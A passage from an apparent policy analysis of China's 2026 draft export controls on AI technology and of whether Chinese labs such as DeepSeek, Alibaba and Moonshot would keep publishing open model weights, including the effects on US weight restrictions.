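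The companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to release their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that he saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and that giving work away earned a company respect. ByteDance operates under the same central policy but keeps its main Doubao models closed, which would be hard to explain if Beijing had been ordering companies to publish.

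The Chinese state has promoted open models and taken some of the credit for their success. In April 2026, CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models alongside figures on China's AI patents. Lambert and Brand had counted only 1.15 billion on Hugging Face by March, so CGTN's total must include other sites or other kinds of model. In July, the state news agency, Xinhua (2026), presented open weights as a way to close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" when he opened the 2026 World AI Conference.

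### DeepSeek after R1

Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1. Four weeks later he was among the entrepreneurs Xi invited to a televised symposium. DeepSeek had become a national success, and people around it became more careful about what left the country.

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company, was holding their passports. It also reported that provincial officials were screening potential investors. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how far the government, rather than the company, was behind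 the passport rule.

DeepSeek kept publishing weights, releasing an improved V3 that same month and an updated R1 in May. The travel limits therefore seem to have protected what the staff knew but had not published, such as failed experiments and plans for the next model.

Beijing also intervened after Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a start-up that had developed AI agents in China before moving to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, the state planning agency led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the sale. Here too, the state was stopping a foreign company from acquiring people and private technology. It had not yet tried to control what Chinese companies released openly.

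### Prohibited and restricted technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technology, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal is in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known as Announcement 48.

The catalogue has two parts. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part under any circumstances, but can export those in the much longer restricted part subject to conditions. In practice, a company needs a licence to export a restricted technology, and China's technology-export regulations give officials up to 30 working days to decide on an application.

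Of the 23 AI entries, 6 are prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note from an American law firm, lists them in English. The prohibited technologies include:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
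- large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service;
- high-performance AI agents used in those same sensitive systems.

The restricted technologies include AI that helps find software flaws, large models trained on "important data", several kinds of AI agent, chip design, and software for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. They also include the core technology of the most powerful models, the entry that matters most for open weights.

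China's internet regulator defines "important data" broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Core data is a smaller and more sensitive category. A developer might have to apply for a licence because it trained its model on such data, even if none of the original data leaves China.

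According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the entry would not apply if the important data was legally available to the public. It also would not apply if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that data had not materially advanced research in its field, the developer had taken security precautions, and the model did not reproduce the data. For a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek's V3, 0.1% would be about 15 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 books. Outsiders could almost never check this without access to the training data.

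The Straits Times combines two of the entries, reporting that the restriction covers models that are trained on important data and also have at least 2 trillion parameters. Both law firms treat these as separate grounds for control. If the law firms are right, a model that large is restricted even if it was trained without important data.

### The three tests for large models

A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or had capability at a "global leading" level. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, design details, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

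**Training compute.** No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. American regulators had used the same threshold, and MOFCOM said it had consulted international practice. Chinese developers are a long way from reaching it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time, according to Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* (2026). By the usual rule, C ≈ 6ND, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, almost twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

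The parameter test already covers some of the best-known Chinese models. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which appears to be the downloadable version of Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November with 2.8 trillion parameters, also belongs on the list. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above the threshold in October, but ChinaTalk expected their next releases to cross it. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 would cross it with roughly three trillion parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

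A parameter threshold catches large mixture-of-experts models that a FLOP threshold would miss, but it is easier to evade. A developer could design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under it.

Under the draft, a model is at a global leading level if it ranks in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking could be for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else, and that the draft does not say whose rankings count. Which models qualify therefore depends on which ranking officials use. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places for use on OpenRouter, so all five would have qualified if officials had counted traffic there. A ranking of general ability might include very few Chinese models.

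Akin notes that a model's rank is assessed at the time of export. A Chinese company would need a licence to export the weights of a new model with 1.5 trillion parameters that ranked eighth. If newer models pushed it down to twelfth three months later, the company would not need a licence, unless the model still ranked in the top ten for some other ability. The test therefore applies mainly to recent models, which would make an American restriction pointless soonest.

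### What developers could still do

The ministry explained the exceptions in a set of answers, which CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces in full. The ministry said the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that meets at least one of the three tests.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
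|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | No control |
| Publishes new weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |

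The controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. An unpublished model is not yet in the public domain, so its first release would be an export. For such releases, the ministry promised automatic licences and similar measures that would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file. Global Times translates this as allowing exports "to proceed upon registration".

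China already uses automatic licences for some freely traded goods, mainly to keep track of them. If MOFCOM handles open weights the same way, a developer would lose little time but would still have to tell the government before publishing, which American export law does not require. The word "basically" also allows for exceptions.

The ministry did not define open-sourcing in its answers. It probably meant publishing the weights, since Chinese officials and companies normally use the term that way. If it meant publishing the training data and code as well, few Chinese models would qualify for the automatic licence. It is harder to guess how the ministry would treat a model licence that excludes whole countries, such as the one for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

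Under the draft, publishing a model's weights would not exempt a company's other secrets from control. If DeepSeek published a 3-trillion-parameter model but kept the training code private, it would still need a licence to give the code to a foreign partner. This is much the same policy that DeepSeek's staff apparently encountered in 2025, which let published models leave China but kept unpublished know-how in the country.

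Serving foreign users online would be simpler still, because it would need no licence. A Chinese company that did not want to deal with MOFCOM could offer its model through an API without releasing the weights. The US government took the opposite view of online use in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that the ministry has not defined lightweight deployment in detail, so calling a model "on-device" may not make it exempt. The firm also stresses that the automatic licence and the other concessions remain proposals until the final catalogue takes effect.

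### The registration duty

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register the export with MOFCOM first, even if the export had already begun. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers:

- transfers of ownership to someone abroad;
- licences for use abroad;
- changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control;
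- anything else that MOFCOM specifies.

ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license. The rule about foreign control would also cover another sale like that of Manus, even if the company moved to Singapore.

The list doesn't mention publishing weights. Publishing could count as licensing technology for use abroad, since an open licence lets anyone abroad use the model. But registrants are asked for the recipient, the destination and the expected value, and a developer that puts a file on Hugging Face can't know who will download it. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. A month after the announcement, Akin still considered the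 scope of the duty to register unsettled.

On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The headline's "approval" is probably too strong, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguish registration, which is meant to collect information and guard against risks, from a licence, which officials can refuse.

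Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state-media account did not identify any models, destinations or documents. MiniMax provided firmer evidence the next day, when it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration needed to open-source and license some recently released and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Its statement is reliable because a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading the exchange. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash the same day.

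These cases show that registration can take a week or less. They are weaker evidence of how the ministry will treat the largest models, because M3.1 Flash has only 428 billion parameters and DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion. The companies may have registered because of the top-ten test, because of the entries on agents, or as a precaution.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it is well above the parameter threshold and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began. Whether Moonshot registered is not public. Either it did and the ministry let the release go ahead, or it didn't and the ministry has not visibly objected.

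The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final text by early December. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* still described the text as a draft on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did too on 3 December, though the law firm may have written it earlier. A longer wait would not be unusual. MOFCOM proposed its previous additions, on battery technology, in January 2025 and adopted them that July.

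### The draft as a brake

Some observers think Beijing is preparing to slow or stop the release of its best models. The strongest evidence is the talks held before the draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that MOFCOM led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

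The Financial Times reported in July that the ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about export controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that the measures could have applied to open-weight models and to unreleased models. Officials were therefore seriously considering limits on open release at about the time Xi was publicly praising open source.

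ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing and battery material manufacturing. In 2020, after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, Beijing added algorithms to the list, which gave it a say over any sale. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura called the new draft "more than routine maintenance" in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets.

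Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also spoke of keeping core technologies from leaving the country. They said the controls were revised because China used to import most of its technology and now exports a good deal. A country that exports technology has more to lose by giving its best work away.

The draft would also make it easier for Beijing to restrict open releases later. To stop Moonshot from publishing a model now, Beijing would probably have to rely on informal pressure or some broader security power. Once weights are in the catalogue, it could withdraw the automatic licence for open releases and require an ordinary application, without changing anything else in the law. The uncertainty alone may influence companies before then, and Alibaba has already launched its newest flagship without releasing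 the weights.

### The draft as a boundary that protects openness

The ministry said clear limits will let most Chinese AI go abroad safely, and that companies will still be able to export the great majority of it freely. It said it supports open source but wants to keep dangerous tools away from "non-state actors or malicious entities". It also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which would matter for a fixed threshold like 2 trillion parameters because more models will meet it each year.

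The concessions in the draft are better evidence than the ministry's language, because a government would be expected to describe its controls this way. Officials chose to include open release in the list of activities that qualify for an automatic licence. For models that companies publish, they chose an option near the lighter end of those under discussion that summer, and they kept outright prohibition for a few sensitive uses and kinds of data.

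Companies seem to have influenced the revision. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that the ministries began work on it in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who compared the published version with a draft from a few months earlier, said that it reflected several of the companies' concerns and suggestions. Their remarks come from the same state-linked account that announced the registrations, and that account had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign users. The account also said that the ministry had explained at greater length what it would leave alone than what it would control. The published answers support this, at least for AI.

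China has diplomatic reasons to keep its models available. The ministry promised extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, and linked the promise to its support for developing countries. Beijing would struggle to present itself as the country that shares AI if it stopped its companies from sharing their best models. However, it could keep the promise with last year's models, so this is a reason to keep some weights open but not necessarily the strongest ones.

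The evidence so far supports this second reading. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, Moonshot published a model that clearly met the parameter test, and no developer has reported that the ministry blocked a release. But this evidence covers less than two months, when the ministry was still collecting comments and had good reason to avoid alarming anyone. The final wording of the automatic licence will be better evidence, especially any conditions that allow officials to refuse one.

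The answer may also depend on the kind of model. Akin says the automatic licence is available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish prohibited ones. The entry on malicious code is supposed to cover tools that could attack critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model that is good enough at building exploits might fall under that entry, depending on how officials interpret the thresholds. It might instead count as a restricted tool for finding software flaws, since the same skills serve both purposes.

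An American rule against publishing models with strong hacking abilities would delay attackers for longer if Beijing took the stricter view. There is no sign yet that Beijing has done so for a published model. Anyone can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Moonshot's own figures is better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

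## Whether Chinese openness would survive a Chinese lead

Even if Beijing licenses open releases automatically, a company still has to want to publish. So far Chinese developers have published their weights while trailing the best American models. ChinaTalk calls them "fast followers" that gave up revenue but gained trust and worldwide adoption. A company with the best model in the world might keep its weights private.

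No Chinese developer has clearly led in general language models, so there is no direct test of whether one would keep publishing its weights. The best evidence comes from flagship models that Alibaba kept closed, video models, Meta, and what DeepSeek's founder has reportedly told investors.

### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

A company that has finished a model can publish the weights or offer only a hosted service. Compared with the hosted service alone, publishing pays as long as

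adoption + talent + trust + outside improvement > lost service revenue + political cost.

Nobody can put reliable figures on most of these, but we can say how each would probably change if a follower became the leader.

Free weights give people a reason to try a model they would otherwise ignore. Customers would seek out the world's best model anyway, so publishing its weights would bring the company fewer extra users. Openness may also help a leading company less with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that sharing work "attracts talent" and causes no significant losses. A leading company can attract researchers in other ways, though it may lose some who want to publish their work.

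Chinese developers would also benefit less from outside improvements to their models if they took the lead. A follower can learn from stronger developers who examine and adapt its model, but a leader's rivals would have more to learn from its weights than it could learn from their work.

If a Chinese lab took the lead, the largest change would probably be in how much revenue it loses by publishing weights. A lab that is behind can't charge much, because customers who want the best model buy another one. A leader can charge a premium while it is the only seller, but publishing the weights ends that by letting other companies host the same model.

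A lead would also make publishing weights politically riskier for Chinese companies. They could no longer defend releasing a model with strong hacking skills by pointing out that better ones already exist, and Beijing would have more reason to object if one of them gave away the best model in the world.

Foreign customers' distrust is the one reason for openness that a Chinese lead wouldn't weaken. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a Chinese server would have the same worry even if that server ran the best model available, and publishing the weights would still be the easiest way to win its business.

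### Why a shortage of chips favours publishing

A company needs processors to answer every request to a model it hosts, so the processors it has limit how many customers it can serve. Publishing the weights does not lose it a sale that it had no capacity to make. Suppose a company can process 100 units of work a day and its customers want 150. If it publishes the weights and 40 units of demand move to other hosts, its customers still want 110 units, so it still sells 100. If it could process 200 units, the same shift would cut its sales from 150 to 110.

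Moonshot had this problem in July, when it stopped taking new chatbot subscriptions because demand for Kimi K3 had strained its processors, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). It published K3's weights around the end of the month. Moonshot seems to have planned the release before the shortage, so the shortage probably didn't cause it, but it did reduce the revenue Moonshot stood to lose by publishing the weights.

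Publishing a model's weights may still reduce the revenue of a company whose servers are full, because rivals that host the model make it harder for the company to raise its price until demand falls to what it can serve. But those rivals need plenty of processors too.

American chip controls may therefore have the unintended effect of encouraging Chinese companies to publish their finished models, because the controls keep computing power scarce. The incentive would weaken as capacity grew. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A company with that much capacity to fill would have good reason not to let others host its best model.

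### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a hosted service and did not publish the weights. Alibaba has kept most of its flagships closed, so this release does not by itself signal a retreat from openness. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, traces two parallel lines of Qwen models back to 2024, one with open weights and a stronger "Max" line without them.

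| Flagship | Launched | Flagship's weights | Open models from the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max-0428 | April 2024 | Private | Qwen1.5, up to 110 billion parameters |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Private | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Private | Qwen3, up to 235 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Public | The flagship itself, 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Private | Smaller Qwen4 models promised |

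Alibaba already had five proprietary models in March 2025, including Qwen-Max, alongside 18 open ones, according to Journal du Net's *QwQ-32B, Qwen Max… Quel modèle Alibaba Cloud pour quel usage ?* (2025). Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, is therefore too late in dating the company's turn away from open weights to Qwen3-Max in September 2025.

Publishing Qwen3.8-Max was therefore the unusual decision, and competition may explain it. In July Moonshot had promised K3's weights but was still offering the model only through its own app and API, which turned public interest into paying customers. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba wanted to disrupt this.

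Even then, Alibaba kept some features exclusive to its hosted version. 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that this version is based on the published weights but adds several features for business use. Hugging Face lists the download as a text model, while the hosted version also accepts images and video.

Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so its size can't be the reason for withholding it. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes Alibaba's promise that smaller open-weight models "will soon be released", but the promise doesn't specify sizes, a licence or a date. TecAdmin also notes that in longer conversations the service returns the model's reasoning encrypted. Alibaba may be trying to prevent distillation, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

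Beijing's draft export controls, then a month old, may have influenced Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights, but the company had been making the same decision since 2024 without them. Its desire for revenue is enough to explain the decision. According to Jordamøn, Alibaba wants $100 billion a year from its cloud business within five years, and in one week in spring 2026 it launched three models without publishing their weights.

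This only partly supports the idea that a lead would end Chinese openness. Alibaba kept its best models private when they were well behind the American ones, so it did not need a lead to close them. But it continued to publish smaller models, and those made Qwen the most downloaded open model family in the world. A company can apparently get much of the adoption it wants without publishing its best models.

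### Video models and Meta

Chinese companies have been at or near the front in video generation, so video is a closer test of what they do when they lead. Alibaba published its Wan 2.1 and 2.2 video models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times, according to Jordamøn. Alibaba then offered Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only through its API. More than 100 developers supported a public request for the weights of Wan 2.5, but Alibaba had not released them by April 2026.

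Users could therefore download only a version three releases old. This is what the comparison predicts for a company that has already won its audience and has a better product to sell. But this is only one company, and it was closing other models at the same time. Two of Wan's strongest Chinese rivals, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance, were hosted services from the start. The leading Chinese video models are mostly closed today, but Wan is the only clear case here of a developer moving from open to closed.

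Meta did something similar in the United States. It published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that this did not hurt its business because it did not make its money by selling access to models. In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. The open model it released that August, Muse Glimmer, was much less capable than the best Chinese open models.

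When Meta closed its flagship model, it had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google after a disappointing Llama 4, and was spending far more on AI than before. Its case is therefore poor evidence that leaders close their models, but better evidence that a founder's public commitment to openness can give way when the business changes. That matters for how much weight to put on similar promises from China.

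### Stricter licences and weaker hacking skills

A company that finds full openness too expensive can also change its licence terms. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let anyone sell access to the model. Only the largest commercial users had to display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The licence for K3.1 Pro keeps that condition and also requires large hosting companies to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 but published Qwen3.8-Max under its own licence.

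These terms let a company charge the hosts that compete with it, so it loses less revenue by publishing its weights. They could therefore help a leading company stay open. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee see them as the start of a "monetization phase" in which China profits from users who have come to depend on its models. A start-up that needs the newest version does face that risk. But users can keep the weights they already have under the old terms, so they are less dependent than they would be with a hosted service.

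Moonshot and Tencent have made it politically easier to publish their models by weakening them at hacking. Moonshot kept general programming in K3.1 Pro's training, and its cuts to the training lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test by only 9.5 percentage points. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, and that nobody has independently verified the results.

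Tencent limited Hy4's security training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, or that it made harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent promised to release a report on its safety tests along with the weights, which would let outsiders judge these claims.

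Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company that is behind can keep that promise while improving its models a great deal, because stronger ones already exist. But if Moonshot means what it said and its model became the best in the world at hacking, it would have to weaken the model or withhold the weights.

The weakening may not last, because someone with enough hacking examples could fine-tune the missing skills back into a published model. A model that already programs well would probably learn them quickly. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk.

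### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for openness

DeepSeek is the best reason to expect some openness to survive. It has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have told investors that he wants to continue.

The evidence is a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting in May 2026. In it, Liang says DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' summary in The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, published the transcript in July, warning that the text came from speech-recognition software and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The state-owned outlet Yicai also reported on the transcript.

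In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek runs on a shared vision rather than formal targets, and that openness is part of that vision. He thinks Z.ai's openness, by contrast, feels forced. He argues that AI may eventually account for about a tenth of the economy, too much for one company to keep. A company that tried would meet resistance, he says, so "restraint" improves DeepSeek's chances of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

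Liang also thinks DeepSeek can make money after it publishes its weights. DonanımHaber's *Amerikalıları zora sokabilir* summarises his argument that weights alone do not create a strong rival, because running a model at scale takes hardware and engineering skill. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months. If the hardware lasts five years, it would bring in six times its purchase price, before electricity and other costs. Liang believes Alibaba or Tencent would spend several times as much to serve the same model, so they would earn much less at DeepSeek's prices.

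Linas, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, found that this pricing rule roughly matches the 545% theoretical profit margin DeepSeek had published in 2025. The match makes the transcript more credible, though a forger could have known the figure.

Liang's argument about restraint applies to a leader at least as much as to a follower, since it is about what a very successful company should do. His argument about cost works only while DeepSeek's models remain cheaper to run than its rivals' models, and DeepSeek publishes many of the methods that make them cheap. He acknowledged that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use about the same amount. DeepSeek is therefore giving up money by choice, and the amount would grow if it had the best model.

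DeepSeek's shareholders may eventually object to its openness. Liang had been reluctant to accept outside money that could change the company's openness, according to an earlier report by GZERO Media. In 2026 DeepSeek nevertheless raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang supplied 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion, according to Sinocism (2026). If the transcript is genuine, the investors had heard Liang's views before the round closed. His large stake should also help him resist pressure.

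Liang has also said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would go "all-in on selling APIs" (translation by The Low Down, 2026). A company that relied on those sales would have more reason to keep its best model private.

The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours, according to ChinaTalk's essay. Liang therefore gave his reasons for openness without addressing whether a model might be too dangerous to publish, or whether Beijing might think so.

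### A control that tightens as Chinese models improve

One test in Beijing's draft controls, a place in the world's top ten, would cover more Chinese models as Chinese companies succeed. If Chinese developers went from holding three of the ten places to eight, the test would cover eight of their models instead of three. The number could be larger, since a high rank on one narrow measure may be enough. Qwen3.8-Max already ranked fifth for text and second for images on the public Arena leaderboards (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*).

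This requires little more than paperwork while licences for open releases are automatic. If they stopped being automatic, the test would mostly affect the developers of the best models, so China could keep its reputation for openness while withholding the most important weights.

The test could also encourage the developer of a smaller model to delay publishing until newer models push it out of the top ten. In the short term, ChinaTalk notes, companies may instead hurry to publish before the rules are final. A burst of Chinese releases in late 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that openness will last.

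### What a Chinese lead could mean for American restrictions

The delay that an American weight restriction causes depends on when Chinese weights become public, which may be well after the Chinese model exists. Suppose a Chinese developer launches a model g months after an equally capable American one, and comparable Chinese weights appear h months after that. If the American company would have published at launch, the delay is

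L = g + h.

If China leads, g is negative. If L is also negative, the public has the capability before the American company is ready to publish, so a restriction does not delay public access.

If China leads by two months and its developers publish immediately, then g is −2, h is zero, and an American restriction would be pointless as a safety measure. It would also hurt American companies that wanted to build on open weights, because only foreign models of that quality would be available to them. The holdout argument is strongest in this case, which would require DeepSeek or another leading company to keep publishing after it took the lead.

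If the leading Chinese developers waited six months before publishing, L would be −2 + 6, or four months. That is about the lag CAISI found in hacking between GLM-5.3 and the American frontier. A Chinese lead could therefore leave the value of an American restriction unchanged.

If Chinese companies published weakened models that were excellent at office work but poor at hacking, h would be near zero for office work and much longer for hacking. An American rule against publishing models with strong hacking skills could then cause a useful delay, while a rule against all powerful models would mostly harm American developers. But a single Chinese release at full strength would remove most of the benefit, and DeepSeek has not announced capability cuts like Moonshot's.

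If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their flagships, American decisions about publishing would matter more. The best public weights would then come from smaller or older models, so an American company that published its flagship would give the public a much better model. It might be tempted to, because many developers who had relied on Chinese models would be looking for a replacement. A US restriction could prevent that release even if the best model in the world were Chinese.

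The interval between a hosted launch and the release of the weights is the simplest thing to watch. It was about two weeks for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 11 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nine or ten days for Qwen3.8-Max after its full launch. An increase to several months would be a clear change. Testers such as CAISI could check whether a lab had weakened the version it published by running the hosted and published models on the same private hacking tests. The size of the largest open Qwen4 model will give some idea of how much Alibaba is holding back.

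The order in which companies stopped publishing weights would also help show why they stopped. If they wanted more revenue, Alibaba and others with plenty of computing power would probably stop first, while companies short of chips continued to publish. If Beijing were responsible, developers with very different businesses would stop at about the same time.

If Chinese companies took the lead, they seem most likely to delay their open releases or publish weaker versions of their models. That would let them keep much of the adoption and trust they gain from openness while earning more from their newest models and giving Beijing less to object to. Moonshot and Tencent have already moved this way without leading the world. DeepSeek could still prove the prediction wrong by publishing a model that was clearly the world's best, at full strength, on the day it launched.
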